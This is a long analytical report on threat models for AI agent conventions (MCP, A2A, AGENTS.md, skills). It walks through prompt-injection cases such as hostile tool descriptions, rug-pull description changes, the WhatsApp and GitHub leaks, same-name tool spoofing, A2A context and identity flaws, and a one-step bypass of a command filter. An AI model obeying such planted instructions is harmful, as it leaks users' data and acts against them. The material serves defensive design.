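| NSA's criticism | Position after the July 2026 revision | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization is optional | Still optional | No |
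| The protocol doesn't manage tokens over their lifetime | New rules on which server a credential belongs to, and no specific rule on revocation | Partly |
| A stolen session lets an attacker pose as a client | No sessions, but servers have to protect handles | Mostly |
| Servers can direct requests at clients | Servers can ask only while they are handling a client's request | Mostly |
| Implementers decide what to log | A shared format for tracing requests, and no duty to keep an audit log | Barely |
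| A trusted server can change what it does without new approval | No new rule in the list of changes | No |
| Repeating a request may repeat its effects | Clients have to resend requests after a broken connection | No, and possibly worse |

Authors had submitted the July revision's proposals on sessions, server requests and login replies by March 2026, so the revision wasn't a reply to the NSA. It also had motives other than security. The Agentic AI Foundation says one benefit of removing sessions is that any copy of a server can handle any request, which makes a busy service easier to run.

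The NSA's simplest complaint, and the hardest to judge, is that authorization is optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) made it OPTIONAL, and so does the draft that follows the July revision. Some exceptions are sensible, since a server that runs on the user's own machine can take its credentials from the local environment, and one that publishes weather forecasts may have nothing to protect. But the NSA points out that somebody may deploy a weather server without restrictions and later connect it to sensitive data about the people at a location. Rescorla and Korver refused to let protocol designers rely on a closed network for much the same reason. MCP could require authorization for any server that people can reach over a network, and let designers make exceptions if they state the assumption behind them.

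The NSA's complaint that the core specification didn't mandate any management of token lifetimes was probably too broad. Under the July text, authorization servers MUST replace a long-lived refresh token each time a client that can't store secrets securely uses it, and SHOULD keep access tokens short-lived. The changelog doesn't list either rule as new, so both may well predate the complaint. The clearly new rules tie credentials to the server that issued them. Clients MUST NOT reuse them with another server, and MUST register again if the server changes. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, this makes it less likely that one party will wrongly accept a credential meant for another.

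The July revision deprecated MCP's Logging feature, through which servers sent log messages to clients, and pointed developers to general-purpose tools. It also documented a common way to label requests so that a company can follow one task through several programs. This would help investigators after an incident if someone had kept the records. The NSA wanted logs of who called which tool, with exact parameters, but the protocol still leaves this to each implementer. The Security Interest Group's scope includes such records and whether a server that changes after approval needs to be approved again.

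The last row of the table concerns a side effect of the redesign. Earlier versions let a client resume a broken stream and collect the reply it had missed. Under the July rules the reply is lost, and the client MUST send the request again as a new one. If an agent orders a replacement laptop and the connection fails after the server has placed the order, the second request could buy a second laptop. The NSA had already warned that MCP leaves protection against such repeats to implementers, who often overlook it. In RFC 3552's example of the replayed purchase order, an attacker causes the same harm, so an author working through the RFC's seven attacks would have had a good chance of noticing the problem.

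The NSA also objected that MCP gives clients and servers no way to exchange role-based permissions, such as a right to read records but not delete them. OAuth's scopes partly serve this purpose by limiting what a token can do. The best-practices page advises servers to start with a small set of scopes and request more when a task needs them. But if a server doesn't specify which scopes it needs, the client requests every scope the server advertises. Such a server can therefore still end up with the kind of blanket access the NSA criticised in the GitHub case.

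### When the hostile text is a skill

Skill files and AGENTS.md pose a security problem because agents are supposed to obey them. The AGENTS.md format has no required fields, so a project's file can leave out security altogether.

The most developed rules on hostile skills may come from the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its Skills extension, which became final in 2026 and is maintained by an MCP working group, defines how agents find and load skills through MCP servers. According to the company Arcade, the extension has a written security model that treats a skill's content as untrusted input. Shell commands in a skill's header don't run unless the user approves them for that skill, and a skill can't override the user's policies. The host should disclose which server a skill came from. Each file has a fingerprint that reveals any alteration, and a skill can have at most 512 files and 16 megabytes.

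These rules deal well with scripts and tampering. They are less help against a skill whose author meant harm from the start, because the fingerprint only shows that the harmful text arrived intact. It is also hard to treat a skill as "untrusted" when its purpose is to instruct the agent. The skill is useless unless the agent follows its instructions, but following them might lead the agent to use its other tools in ways the user never intended.

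The extension is optional, and its rules apply to skills that arrive through MCP. Arcade praises the ability to use the same SKILL.md over MCP or from a local folder. Someone who copies the folder by hand gets the same instructions, but no fingerprint check or notice of their origin unless the host application adds these itself.

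## What would a threat model for an agent convention have to cover?

A threat model for an agent convention would have to treat the agent as something an attacker can steer. RFC 3552 offers little help with this, because its default attacker controls the network but not the computers at either end. Rescorla and Korver left out compromised computers because protecting against them is "extraordinarily difficult", though they added that a good design can limit the damage.

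The choice made sense in 2003. Rescorla and Korver noted that many credit card payments still crossed the internet unencrypted, so an attacker had the most to gain by targeting the network.

### Already too narrow in 2020

In *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model* (2020), Arkko and Farrell argued that this model was still valid but no longer enough. Most traffic was now encrypted, and attackers had moved on to easier targets. Personal data, for example, now typically leaked from compromised servers that stored it. Some parties also acted against users without having been compromised themselves, such as websites that track visitors and VPN providers that misstate which countries their servers are in. Designers therefore had to consider parties that are compromised or malicious, or whose interests merely differ from the user's.

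Arkko and Farrell also distinguished the ends of a connection from what they called the "real ends". When someone sends an email, encryption protects it on the way to the mail provider's server, but the provider can still read it. The connection ends at the server, while the real ends are the sender and the recipient. Under Arkko and Farrell's principle, anyone in between should get only the information and control that their function requires.

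RFC 3552 assumes that the "end-systems" in an exchange have not been compromised. Arkko and Farrell proposed changing the word to the singular "end-system". Under their wording, a designer could trust only one side of the exchange. Neither draft became an RFC.

### Honest software, wrong instructions

A threat model shouldn't assume even one trustworthy end if that end is an agent. In the GitHub example, the stranger's issue can make the agent act against the programmer without anyone breaking into either end. A designer who applied RFC 3552 conscientiously could still conclude that no end-system had been compromised.

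Arkko and Farrell come closer in their checklist, where they advise designers to be suspicious even of components in their own system. But their reason is that a component may become compromised, which suggests a break-in that somebody could detect and repair. An agent that obeys a planted instruction is working as built, and may behave well on its next task.

It is more useful to assume that an attacker can get text in front of the model and that the model may follow it. The threat model then has to describe which text the attacker can write and what the agent could do after reading it. Some outside analysts already work this way. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) includes attackers who inject prompts but excludes full compromise of the language model. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*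 (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies STRIDE, a standard checklist of six kinds of threat, from spoofing to elevation of privilege. It reports weaknesses in MCP, particularly on the client side, where the model reads what servers send.

### Text and borrowed authority

A threat model should identify who can write each kind of text that reaches the model. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents may treat tool descriptions as instructions, so MCP's list would include tool descriptions as well as tool results.

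A threat model would also have to cover how much weight the language model gives each text. Applications label messages to a model as coming from the system, the developer or the user, and model developers generally train models to prioritize system messages when instructions conflict. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) lists the labels that different agents give to a project's configuration file. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md, its own version of AGENTS.md, as a user message. Pi-mono loads AGENTS.md as a developer message, and Qwen Code, Kimi CLI and Goose load it as a system message. Depending on the agent, a programmer who downloads a stranger's project may therefore give the stranger's configuration file the highest priority.

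The damage an instruction can do depends on what the agent can already access. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that installing a skill adds no privileges to the session, but lets the skill direct an agent that already has the user's files, network access and passwords. The publisher of a convention can't know what each user's agent can access, but can describe a typical setup, as W3C's guide recommends for web specifications.

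### Several servers, one conversation

MCP isolates servers from one another, but the model reads text from all of them in one conversation. A hostile weather server could describe its forecast tool in a way that changes how the agent uses the email server. Someone who analysed either server alone would not find this attack, so the threat model has to cover combinations of servers.

Two servers can also offer tools with the same name, such as "send_message", so the host needs a rule for choosing between them. Anbiaee and colleagues measured how often calls reached the wrong provider under several such rules. They trace the problem to MCP not requiring a check that ties each tool to its server.

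A server can also change a tool after a user has approved it. The worked example at the end of this section covers that threat.

### Who asked for this?

When agents delegate work, the identity of whoever requested it tends to get lost. Suppose the programmer's agent passes the bug reports to an outside company's agent, which passes some of the work to a third agent. Even if the third agent receives a valid token and a correctly signed message, it can't tell whether the request came from the programmer or from text in one of the bug reports.

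Louck and colleagues compared three agent protocols on such points, testing two of them and assessing A2A from published work. A2A passes identity along in short-lived tokens, but their permissions can be too coarse for sensitive data. The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) makes message signatures optional, and in tests without strict settings, attackers could tamper with messages and extract data. Louck and colleagues recommend requiring a signature on every message. A signature would show which agent sent a message, but not whose wishes it reflects. A threat model for delegation should therefore state what each agent can verify about the original user and request, and whether permissions shrink at each step.

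### Behaviour that varies between runs

A model may follow a rule on one run and ignore it on the next, whereas a program that checks signatures does so every time. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that in a study of open-source projects with rules on AI contributions, agents that received no reminder opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. It also reports a study in which agents complied with 67.0% of rules when the rules were only in the prompt, and with 88.3% when a system called ContextCov turned them into checks outside the model.

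Attacks are unreliable too. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) describes tests of malicious standing instructions meant to make agents write insecure code. The effect was small and varied by agent and model, and four of the six changes in security were improvements. Some agents recognized the file as an attack but still produced insecure code, whether or not they flagged it.

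A threat model that lists "the model ignores malicious instructions" as a defence should therefore also report how often attacks succeeded in testing, along with the model, the setup and the date of the test. Even a low success rate can be dangerous when attackers can try often. If an attack works on 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries it once on each of 100 agents has a 63% chance of at least one success.

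### Configuration files and skills

An analyst can examine each MCP message for what might go wrong. A configuration file involves no exchange of messages because the agent just reads it, so most of the seven attacks in RFC 3552 have little relevance. The format also barely restricts the content, so a harmful file can still be valid.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of people who could make a skill dangerous: malicious authors, attackers who take over an honest author's skill, and careless developers. A threat model needs to cover all three because they require different defences. For example, reading a skill before installing it may expose a malicious author, but it won't detect a takeover that happens a month later.

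Takeovers are a realistic concern because some marketplaces list skills that are hosted in other people's GitHub repositories. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found seven abandoned repositories that an attacker could have claimed. This put 121 skills at risk, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations.

The Agent Skills format has one field that looks like a security control, a list of "allowed tools" that a skill's author can put at the top of SKILL.md. Pandey and colleagues explain that the field marks those tools as approved in advance. In at least one major agent, it removes the confirmation prompts for the listed tools and leaves every other tool available, so it doesn't limit the skill to the listed tools, as its name might suggest. Nothing checks the list against what the skill contains.

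Few skill authors use the field. Of 6,061 listings with readable headers, 770 declared any tools, and 59% of those understated what the skill could do. The field also can't express access to passwords. Four proposals in the format's repository would add fields for such permissions. If the designers had written down what happens when a skill's author is hostile, they would probably have noticed that the existing field lets that author turn off a warning.

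### How often do configuration files mention security?

Most agent configuration files don't mention security. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 GitHub repositories and labelled a random sample of 332 by hand. Security came up in 14.8% of the sample, or about 49 files, while 75.9% had instructions on testing. The security material consisted of instructions for the agent, such as advice on avoiding vulnerabilities in the code it writes. It didn't describe how somebody might attack through the file itself.

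The files also change often. Depending on the agent, developers had changed between 59% and 67% of them in more than one commit (a saved set of changes). The median gap between commits was about a day for Claude Code and Codex and three days for GitHub Copilot, so an approval of one version can soon be out of date.

Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, checked whether the security rules that developers write are backed by controls in Claude Code. Yan used a language model to pick out 870 passages about security from 481 public CLAUDE.md files. Only about 4–16% of the rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how closely the control had to fit. For example, a developer can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that exact command, but no built-in control matches "Never commit secrets or tokens" because none can inspect a commit for secrets.

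Both rules look the same in the file, and the developer gets no sign of which one the software can enforce. Yan calls the file a "write-only channel". The percentages are rough, since the search found only about two thirds of the security rules and the files weren't a random sample. But two security practitioners who independently checked 180 passages agreed closely on which rules had a match.

### How many published skills have flaws?

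Published estimates range from under 1% to nearly half. *ClawHub Security Signals* covers one marketplace, where three scanners examined every skill. *SkillsMetric* (2026) describes a scan of 138,133 skills that covered their main text but not their scripts.

| Source | What they examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holzbauer and colleagues | Three marketplaces' own reports | Skills flagged as suspicious or malicious | 6%, 23% and 46.8% |
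| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 skills | At least one flaw, including careless habits | 26.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | The same skills | Patterns that strongly suggest malice | 5.2% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 listings | A verdict of malicious or suspicious | About 5% |
| *SkillsMetric* | 138,133 skills | Text above a risk threshold | 1.75% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 skills | Flags from all three scanners | 0.69% |
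| Holzbauer and colleagues | 2,887 flagged pairs of skill and repository | Pairs still suspicious after a look at the repository | 0.52% |

The figures differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" for deliberate malice, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, because their method can't reliably tell them apart. Holzbauer and colleagues checked whether skills that scanners had already flagged fit their surrounding projects. This check clears many legitimate skills, but a patient attacker could build a convincing project around a harmful one.

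Scanners also struggle with skills that look dangerous for legitimate reasons. The top-scoring skills in *SkillsMetric* were mostly legitimate security tools. In the study by Koc and colleagues, 81.9% of flagged skills were flagged by only one of the three scanners. Some of these researchers work for the project behind the marketplace and others for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners, but the result is not favorable to either organization. The researchers conclude that a skill's risk depends on its declared purpose, the authority it asks for and the setting in which the agent runs.

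In a test reported in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's scanner flagged 73 of 80 malicious skills but also 33 of 60 benign ones. At those rates, its flags would be close to useless in a marketplace where malicious skills are rare. If 1% of skills were malicious, only about one flag in 60 would be correct.

Better scanners would help, but nobody has defined what a skill may do without telling the user, so each scanner's developers have to invent their own standard. Half the listings that Pandey and colleagues examined showed signs that the skill could run shell commands, and 13% showed signs of access to passwords or other credentials. Many of these skills need that access to do their work. A threat model for the format could state which powers a skill must declare, which would give scanners a common standard to check against.

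### Can a text format have a threat model?

A maintainer of AGENTS.md could object that a threat model makes no sense for a plain text file. The file doesn't log anyone in or send messages. All the danger comes from the agent that acts on it, so the agent's vendor should do the analysis. For decades, README files have listed commands for people to run, and nobody has demanded threat models for them.

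The objection is partly right. The steward of a file format can't fix the agents that read it, and most of the defences would have to come from the agents' vendors. But under W3C's guide, the system being analysed can be a "deployment pattern" that a specification introduces or merely assumes. AGENTS.md is useful only because agents load it automatically and follow it. That behaviour is the convention, and it distinguishes the file from a README, where a person reads the command and decides whether to run it.

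Some of the convention's own rules also affect security. The nearest AGENTS.md takes precedence, so someone who gets a new one accepted into a subfolder can override the instructions that the maintainers wrote at the top of the project. Any agent that follows this rule is exposed to the threat.

A threat model for AGENTS.md could probably fit on a page. It would describe who can add or change the file, how much authority an agent should give it, and whether the agent should ask before following one in a newly downloaded project. Many entries would assign responsibility to agent vendors, but the vendors would at least know what the steward expected of them. The objection is weaker for skills, because the format includes scripts and a field that turns off confirmation prompts.

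### A worked example: the tool that changed

An MCP server can change a tool's description after a user has approved the tool, which security researchers call a rug pull. The NSA criticised MCP for allowing such changes without new approval, and the July revision's list of changes includes no rule against them. As of April 2026, PolicyLayer, a security vendor, had found working demonstrations but no confirmed attack on a named victim, so designers could still document the threat before it does much harm.

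An entry for it might look like this. The requirement is an illustration and is not part of MCP.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| System | A host fetches a list of tools from a server. The user approves a tool after seeing its description. The host fetches the list again later and gives the definitions to the model. |
| People affected | The user, anyone whose data the agent can reach, and honest server developers whose updates the defence will delay. |
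| Threat | The server's owner, or someone who has taken over the server, changes an approved tool's definition so that it steers the agent against the user. |
| Response | Reduce the threat by tying each approval to the exact definition that the user approved. |
| Requirement | When a user approves a tool, the host MUST store a fingerprint of its complete definition. The host MUST compare every definition it fetches with the stored fingerprint. If they differ, the host MUST NOT give the new definition to the model or call the tool until the user has seen the change and approved it. |
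| Residual risk | The first definition may already be hostile. The server can change what the tool does without changing its definition. Users may approve changes out of habit. |

A fingerprint reveals changes only in the text it covers, so it has to cover the tool's whole definition, including the parts that an approval dialog usually leaves out. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal project built on the July revision, jkelly-dev1 tried eight changes to a tool, and a fingerprint of only what the dialog had shown caught one. The test was small and the developer chose the changes, but it shows that a rule requiring hosts to "detect changed descriptions" would be too loose.

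The host also has to keep the new definition away from the model. Blocking calls to the tool isn't enough, because a hostile description can influence how the agent uses other tools as soon as the model reads it.

MCP's existing notices don't solve the problem. A server that supports them is expected to tell clients when its list of tools changes, and clients are then supposed to fetch the list again. But a hostile server can withhold the notice, and clients can fetch the list without asking the user. Most agents fetch it only once per session, according to tianpan.co's *The MCP Tool List Grew Mid-Session* (2026).

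The July revision makes the comparison easier. Its rules no longer let the list vary between connections, so an unexpected difference is more likely to be a real change. The Model Context Protocol still allows the list to depend on the user's permissions. If a user grants wider access and more tools appear, the host should treat them as new and ask for approval.

False alarms are the main drawback. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* points out that developers reword descriptions in ordinary updates, and a fingerprint can't distinguish that from an attack. The blog suggests that companies send changes with a new version number to a re-approval queue instead of raising a security alert. Security staff would get fewer alerts, but an attacker can change a version number too, so somebody still has to read the queue.

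Digital signatures could remove some of the uncertainty. *etdi concepts* describes the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, a proposed addition to MCP that combines cryptographic verification of tool definitions with explicit consent. As with signed agent cards, the signatures would expose an impostor but not a hostile developer, so the host would still need to ask the user about changes.

Writing the entry also exposes a gap elsewhere in MCP. The requirement depends on the user having already approved the tool, but MCP's rule on consent isn't binding, and a host that never asks for approval would have no fingerprint to compare. The maintainers would have to make the first approval compulsory too, or list hosts that don't ask for it under residual risk.

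Anyone could test whether a host follows the requirement by connecting it to a server that changes one word of a tool description and checking what reaches the model. No such test exists for a server that keeps the description but changes what the tool does. In that case, the host can only limit the damage, for example by giving the server as little access as possible.

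## Would written threat models have caught the faults found so far?

Written threat models would probably have caught several of the known faults in A2A and MCP, mainly those where the specification lacks a rule. They would have done little to prevent programming mistakes, and no document can stop a language model from sometimes following hostile instructions.

The test is whether an author who answered the standard questions before release would have come across each fault. Those are the five questions in W3C's guide, plus the seven attacks in RFC 3552. What a threat model could have changed depends on where the fault came from:

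- A design gap is a missing or faulty rule in the specification, which every compliant product inherits.
- An accepted risk is one that the designers knew about and left for others to handle.
- An implementation error is a mistake in a particular product.
- A model weakness comes from the way language models treat text, and no specification removes it.

### Eleven flaws in A2A

A2ABreak, the analysis of A2A version 1.0.0 by Lotfi and colleagues, is a systematic search for design gaps. It uses language models to turn the specification into something a program can search:

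1. One pass extracts definitions, such as the states a task can be in. A separate pass extracts every rule with a keyword like MUST or SHOULD. After merging these and checking them against the original text, the researchers had 929 statements.
2. Only 283 of the statements describe a state or a change of state. A2ABreak builds a finite-state machine from them, which is a map of every condition an exchange can be in and every event that moves it to another. The finished map has 37 states and 76 transitions.
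3. A language model searches the map for weak points, such as a sensitive step that requires no permission. Five searches produced 17 different candidates.
4. An automatic check discards a candidate unless the attack fits the map, a party that obeys every rule could carry it out, and the missing protection is absent from the whole specification.
5. Three of the researchers review the remaining candidates by hand.

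The automatic check accepted 16 candidates. The reviewers confirmed 11, found one duplicate, and rejected four because existing rules already prevented the attacks. Without the duplicate, 11 of the 15 candidates were real, which gives the reported precision of 73.3%.

Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with the share of real flaws found. The score implies that this share was 100%, which can only mean that the automatic check kept every real flaw among the 17 candidates. Nobody has a complete list of A2A's flaws, and there may well be others.

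One complete run cost $40.97 in model fees, of which $34.67 went to building the map. The 11 flaws came from five searches, so finding them cost somewhat more. Reviewing each candidate by hand took 15 minutes or less, so all 16 took at most four hours. These figures don't include developing the tool or the human checks between its stages.

The researchers also gave the specification directly to Claude Opus 4.6, the model that searched the map, and asked it for attacks. Two attempts produced nine candidates. All nine failed the checks, mostly because a rule in the specification already prohibited the attack. The comparison is slightly unfair, since A2ABreak had five attempts. It also matters less for threat models, which should list both threats and the rules that prevent them. An attack that a rule already prevents therefore belongs in a threat model, even though it is useless as a vulnerability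 report.

### A conversation without an owner

An A2A agent can keep a running conversation with a client, called a context, which may hold preferences, approvals and business data from several tasks. The specification ties each task to the client that created it, but it has no such rule for contexts. Suppose several companies use the same remote agent to sort bug reports:

1. One company's agent sends a series of tasks, and the context fills up with details of an unreleased product.
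2. An attacker with an ordinary account at the remote agent learns the context's identifier.
3. The attacker sends a new task with that identifier. The remote agent checks only that the identifiers in the message are consistent, and accepts the task.
4. The remote agent uses the company's history to answer, so the reply can reveal confidential details. The attacker's message also stays in the history, where it can distort later answers to the company.

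Lotfi and colleagues propose that each context belong to the client that created it. A server MUST then reject messages from anyone else unless the owner has agreed to share the context.

The attacker has to learn the identifier, which could be difficult if identifiers are long and random. Still, someone writing a threat model would very likely have noticed the problem. Websites have had the same fault for decades, for example when changing a number in the address brings up another customer's order. MCP's security guidance has a rule against it for handles. A2A's designers had already decided who could use a task, so listing everything the remote agent stores should have led them to ask who could use a context.

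### Identity that stops at the next agent

Each A2A agent knows the identity only of the agent that contacts it. This causes trouble when a task passes through several agents and one of them needs a password or other credential:

1. A user gives a task to agent A. Agent A passes it to agent B, which an attacker controls, and agent B passes it to agent C.
2. Agent C needs access to an outside service, so it replies that it requires authorization.
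3. The reply travels back through B and A to the user. It doesn't identify the agent that needs access, so the request appears to come from A.
4. The user obtains the credentials and sends them down the chain. Agent B keeps a copy and can use it again later.

The service that issues the credentials can't detect this either, because A2A gives it no information about the chain. Lotfi and colleagues propose adding a signed token that identifies the original user and the agents involved, and restricting credentials so that only the intended agent can use them.

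RFC 3552 requires authors to state the assumptions behind authentication. For A2A, an accurate statement would have been that each agent can verify only its immediate caller. The weakness would have been fairly obvious in a protocol designed for chains of agents, and developers would have had a warning even without a fix. But a hurried author could have written only that OAuth handles authentication.

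### Skills that nobody has checked

An agent card lists an agent's skills, but the agent's publisher writes the list and A2A provides no way to verify it. A malicious agent could advertise expertise in tax, receive a company's confidential accounts, steal them and return invented figures. It could do this without breaking any of A2A's rules, and a signature on its card wouldn't show that the claimed expertise was false.

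The researchers suggest that independent organisations certify skills and that clients check the certificate before they delegate a sensitive task. This fix is weaker than the other two because a certificate can't guarantee what an agent does with a particular task. For example, an agent correctly certified as good at tax could still steal the accounts.

This flaw therefore seems closer to an accepted risk than a design gap. A2A deliberately hides how agents work, so some of that trust is unavoidable. A threat model would list the danger as a residual risk, so a company could read about it before sending its accounts to an unfamiliar agent.

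### The reply from A2A's maintainers

Lotfi and colleagues reported the context and identity flaws, which they consider the most severe, to A2A's maintainers and proposed fixes. The project's Technical Steering Committee has responded, and the researchers say they are working with it to address the flaws in the specification. They don't say which fixes the committee has accepted.

The researchers also tested their three fixes in simplified mathematical models of the protocol. In each case, a program found a way around the desired security when the model had only A2A's existing protections, but found none once the fix was added. Nobody has yet reproduced all the attacks on running agents, and the researchers leave that to future work.

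The other eight flaws include data that keeps streaming after a client loses access, agents that delegate to one another in a circle until all are stuck, and paused tasks that never time out.

### Messages, repositories and a test program

MCP's known faults are more varied. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to both a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server had no access to WhatsApp, but instructions in its tool's description led the agent to expose the user's messages through the trusted server. The malicious server had shown a harmless description at installation and switched to the hostile one after its second use.

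The underlying cause was a weakness in the language model, which treated a tool description as a command. A gap in MCP's design made the attack harder to notice, because MCP did not require new approval when a description changed. MCP's designers had seen part of the danger, since the specification already warns that descriptions may be untrustworthy. Writing a threat model would have required them to state what an untrusted description could do once the language model had read it.

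The GitHub case, in which an agent can copy private code into a public repository, also has more than one cause. In the version with the stranger's issue, the agent obeys text it should have treated as data. The NSA describes a version in which the tools are malicious or compromised, so even a perfectly obedient model would not prevent the leak. Both versions are so damaging because the user has granted access to every repository. GitHub could have recommended narrower access in a threat model for its server, whereas MCP's maintainers could only have advised GitHub to do so.

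CVE-2025-49596 was an ordinary implementation error in MCP Inspector, a testing program that a threat model for the protocol would have had little reason to cover. The NSA also reports open-source agents that ran commands hidden in tool parameters because nobody had sanitized the input. A threat model could have warned developers that parameters may come from an attacker, but they would still have had to write the input check.

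### Two tools with the same name

Some applications find MCP tools by name in public registries or on the local machine. According to the NSA, attackers can exploit this by offering a tool with the same name as a legitimate one, so that the application loads their code instead.

Anbiaee and colleagues tested the problem with a payment assistant. Two servers offered a tool with the same name for authorizing payments, one from the approved payment company and one from an attacker. The attacker's tool returned convincing approvals. The researchers ran the same request 100 times under each set of conditions:

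| How the application chose | Conditions | Calls that reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| First tool in the list | Approved server listed first | 0 of 100 |
| First tool in the list | Attacker listed first | 100 of 100 |
| Best match for the request | Approved tool had the more convincing description | 0 of 100 |
| Best match for the request | Attacker had the more convincing description | 100 of 100 |
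| Best match, with ties broken at random | Attacker copied the description | 52 of 100 |

The results follow almost directly from the rules. An application that always takes the first tool will do so 100 times out of 100, and one that chooses randomly between two identical tools will be wrong about half the time. The researchers also built the application themselves, so the figures don't measure how often real products choose the wrong tool. But they show that a product can follow MCP and still send a payment request to an attacker.

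An author could have found this design gap by describing the system carefully, since anyone describing a single list of tools from many servers would immediately have to ask what happens when two names match. Software developers already knew the danger because, by 2021, attackers had exploited matching names in public package registries. Anbiaee and colleagues propose tying each tool to its provider with cryptographic signatures. Labelling each tool with its server would be a simpler start, though someone would still have to decide which server to trust with payments.

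### Who is responsible for starting a local server?

MCP's maintainers and the security company OX Security disagree about whether one of these faults is a fault at all. When an MCP server runs on the user's own machine, the application has to start it. Cantina, another security company, explains that the application's configuration holds a command, which MCP's official software libraries run as a new program. The application and the server then communicate through a local channel called stdio.

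The MCP libraries run any command they receive, even one unrelated to MCP. In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* called this a "critical, systemic vulnerability". OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* traces the problem to the direct path from configuration to execution, which exists in every programming language's version of the libraries.

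The danger arises when an outsider can change the configuration. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes products whose public web pages let visitors enter a command that then ran on the company's server. OX Security ran commands on six live platforms and got a test server accepted by nine of 11 marketplaces. Developers had issued patches for only three of the ten products in the advisory's table of vulnerabilities.

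The figures in the report's title are less informative. One installation can account for many downloads, and a server is exposed to this attack only if an attacker can influence what it launches. OX Security also sells software that detects the problem, so it has a commercial interest in a large estimate.

According to OX Security, Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes a competing product, quotes Anthropic's January response: "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". Other companies gave similar answers. LangChain, which makes a popular toolkit for building agents, replied that application developers must check untrusted input themselves. According to bdtechtalks's *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the makers mainly argued that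 a universal standard should be flexible and avoid restricting what developers can run.

MCP's maintainers say in their *Security Policy* that the libraries don't try to protect the application and a local server from each other, because the server can already run code once the user has started it. The policy states that the stdio connection "is not a sandbox", so anyone who wants to restrict a local server has to set up the isolation separately.

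The maintainers have a good case about the connection itself. A function for starting programs has to start programs, and a user who can edit the configuration could usually run the same command without MCP. But this assumes that whoever chose the command had the right to run it. On the vulnerable web pages that OX Security reported, a stranger chose a command that ran on somebody else's machine.

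OX Security's case against Windsurf, an AI code editor, breaks the assumption in another way. According to bdtechtalks, hostile text could lead the AI to add a dangerous command to the configuration file. Windsurf applied the edit and ran the command without asking the user. Delimarsky's 2025 proposal already required a warning before one-click installation, but here the agent itself changed the settings.

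OX Security wanted the libraries to run only commands from a declared list or an approved set. Flowise, a tool for building agents, had a similar filter that allowed only certain commands and removed special characters. According to the blog flyingpenguin, OX Security got past it in one step by adding an option to an allowed command. The blog cites this as proof that developers can't be expected to solve the problem themselves. The bypass is also a problem for OX Security's proposal, because the libraries would need to control the options of approved commands too.

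The design is therefore an accepted risk, and the public web pages are implementation errors. The Windsurf case combines a model weakness with a missing approval step. A threat model would probably not have changed the decision to let applications start local servers. But it could have stated that anyone who controls the configuration can run code on the machine, and that applications MUST NOT accept commands from strangers or from the model without the user's approval. That would have been much more useful to developers than a general warning about malicious servers.

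### What would have changed?

Most of the faults have more than one cause, so the table shows the main one first:

| Fault | Where it comes from | Likely effect of a threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts without owners | Design gap | A rule on who may use a context |
| Identity lost between agents | Design gap | A way to pass identity on, or a clear warning |
| Unchecked skill claims | Accepted risk, arguably a design gap | A warning about what signatures don't prove |
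| Matching tool names | Design gap | A rule for telling tools apart |
| WhatsApp messages | Model weakness and design gap | New approval when a description changes |
| Access to all GitHub repositories | Model weakness and excessive access | Advice to grant less access |
| MCP Inspector | Implementation error | Little or none |
| Local server launch | Accepted risk and implementation errors | Earlier, more specific duties for developers |

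Threat models would have helped most with design gaps, because a steward can add a rule before anyone has built products without it. They would also have made it easier to tell a design gap from an accepted risk. A2ABreak doesn't count a vague statement that implementers should handle something as a deliberate design choice. The test is reasonable, but A2A's designers might disagree with some of the results. If they had explained which threats they were leaving to implementers and why, the researchers could have challenged the decision itself.

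The main benefit of documenting accepted risks is that developers learn about them in time. The flyingpenguin blog reports that after OX Security's first approach, Anthropic updated its security document to advise caution with stdio. Developers who had already built products would have benefited more from that advice at the start. But according to Cantina, MCP's own guidance treated setting up a local server as a risk that calls for consent and sandboxing, so written warnings don't reach everyone.

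Most implementation errors would have remained even with written threat models. A good threat model can give developers something to test, as OAuth's did, but they may still not run the test or fix the faults it finds.

Weaknesses in the AI models themselves are the hardest case, because an author can be tempted to leave them out. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* covers a server that gives agents access to Vault, a program for storing passwords and keys. The document lists changed tool descriptions and malicious servers that override trusted tools among the threats, but excludes the "inherent vulnerabilities" of the AI models.

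HashiCorp can't fix other companies' language models, so the exclusion is understandable for one product. It would be a serious omission in a threat model for MCP, whose purpose is to pass text from tools to a language model. MCP's maintainers can't fix the language models either, but they can describe what happens when one follows instructions it shouldn't and which rules limit the damage.

### The problem of hindsight

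Anyone who sorts these faults today already knows what they are, and so can easily overestimate what a convention's authors would have found. Lotfi and colleagues assign each of A2A's 11 flaws to at least one of the six threats in STRIDE, but a designer with the STRIDE checklist might not have found all 11, because a category like "tampering" is broad enough to include many attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

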